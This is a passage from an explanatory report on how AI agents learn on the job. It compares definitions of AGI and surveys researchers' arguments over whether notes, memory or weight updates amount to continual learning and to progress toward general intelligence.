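*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for agents, reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that "narrow" and "general" are too coarse. They propose five levels based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. Their scale could capture an agent's progress from three kinds of office work to thirty, but the agent discussed here has mainly improved at the same three.

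Burnell and colleagues' newer framework treats learning as one of ten separate faculties, which also include perception, reasoning, memory and social cognition. Learning means acquiring knowledge or skills, while memory means keeping them. The office agent would have failed to learn if it never grasped that amounts were in cents. If it understood this on Monday but had forgotten it by Friday, its memory would have failed.

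Burnell and colleagues propose testing each faculty with private tasks and comparing the results with those of a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. They consider a score below the human median on any faculty a significant weakness, so excellent reasoning can't make up for poor learning. They also say that AI systems should retain new knowledge and skills over time, and that good tests of learning are still lacking.

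They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, regardless of how its memory works. A notes folder could therefore count, though they admit that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. For a fair comparison, people taking the test should have the same tools.

Under this framework, having the folder matters more than the notes the office agent has saved in it. In a test of learning and memory, the agent would be taught something unfamiliar and questioned about it later. Being able to save notes in the folder might help the agent pass, but the three months of notes about invoices already in it would not.

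### A score for ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this into ten abilities, based on a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, and scores each out of 10, so a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
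| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Most of what this report calls learning falls under long-term memory storage, where both models scored zero. In one test, a person teaches the system a procedure for cleaning up one type of data. After a week's worth of other experience, the system has to apply the procedure when asked to clean up a similar dataset. On-the-spot reasoning includes a related test, worth one point, in which the system has to use feedback to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when the rule changes. GPT-5 scored zero on that too.

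It isn't clear whether an agent's own notes would count as memory. The memory tests must run in a new session with external tools disabled, but the instructions give internet search as their example of such a tool and don't mention notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call long context windows and retrieval from databases "capability contortions", meaning that a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. They suggest that real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, such as a LoRA adapter. This points toward excluding notes. But they also say that current systems lack a lasting, updatable store of private experience, and a folder of notes is at least a simple version of one.

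The office agent's score stays the same if notes don't count. If they do, the agent could gain two points out of 100, because its lessons resemble two one-point memory tests, one on following a user's corrections and the other on remembering a procedure. It would earn these points for remembering, regardless of how much its work improved.

The total can also hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a score of 90 and no long-term memory would still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead combines the scores in ways that penalize such gaps. One example is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. A system with 90 percent in nine abilities and zero in the tenth would therefore score zero, although its ordinary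 average is 81 percent.

The zeros are scores for models from 2023 and 2025. In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, also relied on the 2025 results. Newer agents keep much better notes, so anyone assessing them would have to decide whether notes count.

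In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, one of the definition's co-authors, gave a 50 percent chance that a system will score at least 95 by the end of 2028. The other nine abilities add up to at most 90, so that system would need at least half the points for long-term memory storage.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter, which Morris and colleagues quote, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't mention learning, so a system could meet it by already knowing how to do the jobs or by learning each one after starting it.

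The office agent does best under the charter's definition. If human clerks make mistakes in 15 percent of the same documents, the agent started out worse than the clerks and is now better. But this is only one kind of work, which is far from most work. If the same system could do this in most jobs, keeping separate notes for each, it could qualify as AGI even if nothing it learned in one job helped in another. A company might not care whether the learning transferred, as long as the work didn't change too often. The charter doesn't specify whether the system has to outperform people on its first day or after a month of corrections.

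Morris and colleagues object to defining AGI by economic value because some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. Hendrycks and colleagues object to a narrower version of this definition, in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. The iPhone, for example, has earned billions without being intelligent. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) proposes a new version of the Turing test, based on whether a system can do knowledge work.

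### Hassabis's and Legg's tests

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. Asia Business Daily reported in *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said a system that could do this would be AGI.

The test measures discovery, so the office agent's lower error rate is irrelevant. The agent in its present form couldn't take the test, because its model was almost certainly trained on text about relativity. Learning might still matter indirectly. Einstein worked on the theory for years, and a system attempting something similar would probably have to build on its own partial results. Passing would be impressive evidence of general intelligence, but nearly every person would fail, so a system's failure would show little.

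Hassabis also expects AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities and to perform consistently across them. The office agent does badly by this standard as well. Its notes have made it more uneven, because it has improved only at familiar work.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and a co-author of both of its frameworks, also uses a less demanding standard. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI would also cover exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories. In 2007, Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", as Todd recounts in *Do we already have AGI?*.

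Most people can learn an unfamiliar job, so minimal AGI presumably includes that ability. But minimal AGI depends on how well a system does, whether or not it has recently improved. If the office agent already learned to check leases as well as a typical person would, its lack of progress on leases wouldn't disqualify it. If it learned this much less well, getting better at invoices wouldn't make up for that. The example doesn't specify which is true, and the notes don't change the answer.

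Suppose that a second agent's notes don't improve its monthly reports but halve the number of corrections it needs whenever it starts a new kind of work. By Chollet's measure, this agent has become more intelligent and the first has not, although an employer with the same invoices every month would still prefer the first. On the memory tests in *A Definition of AGI*, the second agent might score no higher than the first, because those tests check what a system retains, not how quickly it learns the next task.

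## The dispute over whether these gains are progress toward general intelligence

People who mean roughly the same thing by AGI still disagree about what learning agents show. Their arguments often mix three claims: that AGI requires continual learning, that continual learning would be enough to produce AGI, and that the gains so far are a sign of AGI getting closer. Someone can believe any one of these without believing the others.

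### Patel and Sutskever on the missing ability

In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He had spent more than 100 hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts and choose clips for his show, and he rated their work five out of ten. His human editors became very good at their jobs by noticing small things and working out what the audience liked. The models could pick up his preferences during a session but lost them when it ended. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

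Patel doubts that notes can fill the gap. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each make one attempt and leave. After each attempt, someone writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play. Patel argues that no student will play well on the first try, however good the notes become.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast that November, but he questioned the common picture of AGI as a system that can do every job on the day of its release. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying that "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. Sutskever imagined a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows very little but is eager to learn, which suggests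 a system that can learn any job. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that his company might soon show its product.

Patel's forecast has since changed a great deal. In August 2026, he still treated continual learning as something to come in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected superintelligence by 2030, although earlier in the year he would have said it was most of a decade away.

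Patel had not concluded that agents now learn well. His follow-up of 24 November, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), called GPT-6 "narrow intelligence" that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He had come to believe that AI will soon automate AI research, where progress is easy to measure, and that the automated researchers will find what is missing. His evidence includes Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. A contributor to the forecast *AI 2027* had made much the same argument in reply to Patel in 2025, and gave even odds of flexible continual learning by the end of 2028.

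### How the predictions for 2026 turned out

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic from the start. According to Transformer, he said in August 2025 that there was some evidence continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

Some optimists expect the problem to shrink as models improve. Transformer also reports that Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI told readers of his newsletter that continued scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, gives a more detailed version of this case before arguing against it. Employers often say that new staff take six months to become useful. If a context window could hold a record of those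 six months, a model might learn the job without any change to its weights.

With less than a month of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction has not come true on a strict reading. No public test has shown an agent learning new kinds of work as readily as a person does. The best system in Continual Learning Bench improved far less than it could have, though the benchmark's leaderboard doesn't cover the newest models. Patel, who has followed the question closely, still says agents lack basic learning abilities.

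Douglas's claim has some support if it is read loosely, since "satisfying" is vague enough to cover many results. Anthropic's agents now review and correct their notes between tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 was among the first models to improve substantially by practising a board game. Amodei's statement was more cautious and has held up better, since these gains came without a reported change in the models' basic design.

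Other researchers are trying to change that design. Google's Titans adds a small memory network that updates its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Google's Nested Learning method lets some layers change quickly and others slowly, so that new lessons do less damage to old ones. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". To meet Liu's own, much higher standard, a system would have to collect its training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was solving, and absorb the result without overwriting older memories.

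In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind AI research within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier to run, but he now doubts it will make the models "dramatically different in nature".

### Two accounts of what language models lack

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the field made a mistake when it separated training from use. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn for as long as they run. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast episode from October 2026, Sutton even objects to the term "continual learning", because "All learning is continual".

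The two men defend this with what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant updating. On this view, a bigger training run would improve the approximation but never make it complete. Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. Nobody can measure such a share, so the figure mostly shows how much he thinks is missing. He also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm for networks that keep training. The pair's goal is a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses.

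Yu Su, a professor at Ohio State University who runs the agent company NeoCognition, is more positive about language models. AI Engineer's *Intelligence + Continual Learning = Expertise* (2026), a written version of his talk, distinguishes intelligence from expertise. Intelligence is the ability to reason through an unfamiliar problem using the available context, while expertise is the ability to act reliably, efficiently and with judgment in a particular domain.

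Su argues that every company has its own rules, even if it uses the same software as others. Scheduling a meeting, for example, requires knowing whose time has priority and what is urgent, as well as finding a free hour. In Su's view, a stronger model without continual learning becomes the "world's smartest novice". It can work on almost any problem, but may need a hundred parallel attempts where an expert would look in the right place first.

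He also speculates about "escape intelligence", a level of ability beyond which a good enough learning algorithm could keep adding expertise without a smarter underlying model. If current models are already past that level, better learning methods could matter more than larger models. The idea depends on someone finding such an algorithm.

Most of these people have a stake in the answer. Sutton, Javed and Su run companies that will do better if continual learning matters, while Amodei and Douglas work for one that sells today's models.

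Sutton and Su also use the word "intelligence" differently. Sutton treats learning as a central part of intelligence, while Su treats it as the way an intelligent system gains expertise. The office agent that halved its mistakes on monthly reports has gained expertise in Su's terms, even if it is no more intelligent.

### Whether notes can carry a skill to new work

The most common objection to note-taking agents is that they only memorize. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on learning through documents and saved memories, distinguishes having the right information from being able to do more with it. It argues that notes supply the information, but the real gains in intelligence come with the next generation of models.

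Continual-ARC supports this, since only weight training clearly improved results on unfamiliar puzzles, although the trained model had a stronger model to imitate. But the experiment left out the strongest commercial models. These take better notes than earlier models, so their notes might help more on unfamiliar puzzles.

Other results contradict the stronger claim that written lessons never generalize. The skill libraries of SimSkill and Voyager helped with new tasks, though only in the same simulator or game. Hyperagents showed more distant transfer, but of code for improving agents rather than notes about a job.

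The saxophone comparison is also weaker for office work than for music. A beginning saxophonist has to learn to control breath and fingers, which is hard to describe in text. A language model that reads notes on a company's invoices can already interpret invoices, and may need only a few facts about that company. Patel accepts that text works better in software engineering than in most fields. Even there, he found that Claude Code would undo an optimization it had worked out with him, because the compaction summary had left out the reason for it. A better summary could have kept the reason, though.

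### Whether learning has to change the weights

An article in Transformer describes learning as, at its core, a model updating its weights. It compares Claude to the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The survey by Gao and colleagues counts any lasting change in behavior that comes from experience as learning, which would include the tattoos. The two sides can agree on everything an agent does and still disagree about whether to call it learning.

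Part of the dispute is the factual question of whether text outside a model's weights can have the same effect as changing the weights. Patel argues that it can't without using an unreasonable amount of memory. A model stores working data for each token in its context. In Llama 3 70B this comes to 320 kilobytes per token, whereas the weights hold about 0.075 bits per token of training text, a roughly 35-million-fold difference.

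Suppose a job involves reading and writing 30,000 tokens a day. Over six months, or about 125 working days, that would come to 3.75 million tokens and 1.2 terabytes of working data. This is more than eight times the size of the model, and each employee's replacement would need its own copy of the data. Newer designs use less memory to store context, so the amount could fall substantially.

Patel also thinks compressing experience helps a learner generalize, because it keeps the big picture and drops the transcript. One way to compress experience is on-policy self-distillation, which resembles the last stage of Agent-Reflex's training. The model acts as the teacher when it has a long session in its context, and training moves its predictions without that context closer to the teacher's.

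The method needs no verifier, but the teacher must first have learned the right thing from its context, so the method builds on in-context learning rather than replacing it. In Continual-ARC, a related method did not work reliably.

The shortage of data may be harder to overcome. Cursor's code-completion model learns from more than 400 million user requests a day, all of which train it to predict which edits people will accept. One office produces far less data, and much of it is about that office alone.

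### How much help people provide

Critics also point out that people arrange much of an agent's learning. In Continual-ARC, GLM-5.3 Flash learned much more once the researchers told it how to store and reuse programs. Other systems depend on tests, tools and grading that people built in advance.

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, another of Patel's essays, describes a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been checking slides to see whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. The researcher replied that this was a textbook problem a model could easily learn. Patel answers that each lab prepares its slides differently and has many other small tasks of this kind. He argues that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for each task.

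The usual reply is that people depend on help too, since they learn from teachers and textbooks and use methods that others invented. This is fair, but a teacher's remark takes far less work than a custom training pipeline, and the student works out how to practise. A useful comparison would therefore count the human work that each new task requires. The guidance in Continual-ARC required little work per task, because the same instructions served every puzzle. The objection about human help is stronger for training that updates a model's weights, where companies spend billions of dollars on practice environments.

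The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's 2025 essay, sees the gap as one of degree. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could imitate. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work, especially when training rewards them for passing their own checks, and they learn less from each example, but both abilities are improving. He also suspects that for many useful tasks, including independent software work in 2025, something other than a lack of on-the-job learning was holding models back.

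### New knowledge or old knowledge drawn out

A model that improves with practice may just be drawing on something it already learned in training. GPT-4, for example, was surely trained on text about Minecraft before Voyager used it to play the game. Kwon and colleagues found that false rewards worked about as well as real ones, which gives some support to this explanation.

This can't explain every gain. The sales agent could not have learned from public text that one company stores its amounts in cents. Better evidence comes from games a model knows little or nothing about, such as the unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games and Epoch AI's obscure board game. Models that do well at the ARC-AGI-3 games or improve at the board game must be learning something from playing.

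The ability to learn this way could still come from training on many similar games. Under Chollet's definition, that training would count among the system's priors, so the system would get less credit for playing well. Someone who cares only about what the system can do now would have no reason to reduce the credit.

In November, Patel proposed measuring general progress partly by how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, and named this speed as one of the main differences between people and current AI. But in ARC-AGI-3 results published two months earlier, GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median person, which weakens that contrast. ARC-AGI-3's games are abstract and turn-based, so people may still have a clear lead in fast games with large worlds.

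How fast a system learns also depends on what counts as practice. Patel gives the example of EfficientZero, a game-playing system that would probably beat a novice after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game. For each step in the real game, it simulates dozens more, so its learning is much slower if the simulated steps count as practice too.

### One method in many fields

The same cycle of attempting a task, getting feedback and storing the lesson has improved agents at database queries, household tasks, traffic simulation and maths. Some people already see generality in this. Methods developed for one purpose often work for others. Patel notes that researchers invented the transformer for translation, and that reasoning models began with school maths and simple programming.

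But the method needs feedback from each field, and some fields provide very little. NVIDIA used the same AVO agent for chip programs and puzzle games, but had to change the tools and scoring. Patel adds that feedback has to be available many times over. It is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item online, but a thousand copies of the agent can't practise on Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would block them. Developers can build imitation websites for this, but they have no such substitute for an election, which gives one result after months of work.

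Politicians can't practise on a thousand elections either. People cope because they learn a lot from a few ambiguous experiences, so this objection is about how efficiently agents learn. AI companies hope that a model trained on enough repeatable tasks will learn efficiently in other settings too. Patel doubts this, partly because Amodei, a guest on his podcast, said that models trained on short contexts may do worse when users give them long ones. If ability doesn't carry over fully from short contexts to long ones, it may not carry over from office exercises to running a business. Patel admits that he could be reading too much into the remark.

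Greenblatt expects companies to get around much of the problem. They can build many practice environments, use more computation when feedback is scarce, and train a skill once and then copy it to every user. If this works, AI could become very capable in most fields while still needing far more practice than a person does in each one.

### Necessary, sufficient, or a sign of progress

Whether AGI requires continual learning depends first on the definition. The definition in OpenAI's charter doesn't mention learning, but a system without long-term memory can't get the full score in *A Definition of AGI*. Even under the charter's definition, continual learning could be necessary in practice. If Sutton, Javed and Su are right that work is too varied and changes too fast for anyone to train a model on it beforehand, only a system that keeps learning could do most of it.

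According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel's view in 2025 was that continual learning is "both necessary and unsolved". Mowshowitz has said that models would still transform the world even if they stayed at about their current level, with no continual learning. The two views are compatible, since a technology can have enormous effects without being AGI. Patel's newer position adds the possibility that systems without continual learning could discover how to achieve it, even if AGI requires it.

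Patel made the boldest claim for sufficiency in a 2025 essay. He argued that an AI that learned on the job as people do could pool the lessons of all its copies, so that one system would in effect be learning every job in the world. He thought this might quickly amount to superintelligence without further advances in algorithms. Greenblatt replied that it might not happen so quickly if efficient learning takes a lot of computation. Patel's claim is also limited to an AI that learns as well as a person. Keeping lessons is not enough on its own, since the office agent remembers everything about invoices but makes no progress with leases.

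The third claim, that current gains show general intelligence is getting closer, is the hardest to test. Models seem to be getting better at learning from practice, but both Patel and the optimists expected partial gains. Patel predicted in 2025 that companies would release a "broken early version" of continual learning before anything that learned like a person. Partial gains also don't show how long the rest will take. Better evidence would be a fall in the number of corrections an agent needs each time it starts an unfamiliar kind of work.

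### Questions of fact and questions of definition

Some premises in the dispute are open to experiment, while others depend on what people choose to call learning or general intelligence.

| Premise | Type | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning means changing the weights | Definition | Agreement on how to use the word |
| Notes can't hold what a job teaches | Fact | Months of the same work by agents with notes and agents with trained weights |
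| Notes don't help with unfamiliar tasks | Fact | Continual-ARC with the strongest models |
| Work is too varied to learn in advance | Fact | Tests of new models inside many companies, before and after experience there |
| Learning with human help doesn't count | Mostly definition | Agreement on how much help to allow, then a count of it |
| AGI has to learn new jobs, even if it starts out able to do most existing ones | Definition | Agreement on what AGI is for |

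A small change in wording can turn a claim about definitions into a testable prediction. For example, "a model with fixed weights can't learn" is a claim about the word "learn", but Patel could use his own podcast to test the claim that such a model can't become as good an editor in six months as a new employee.
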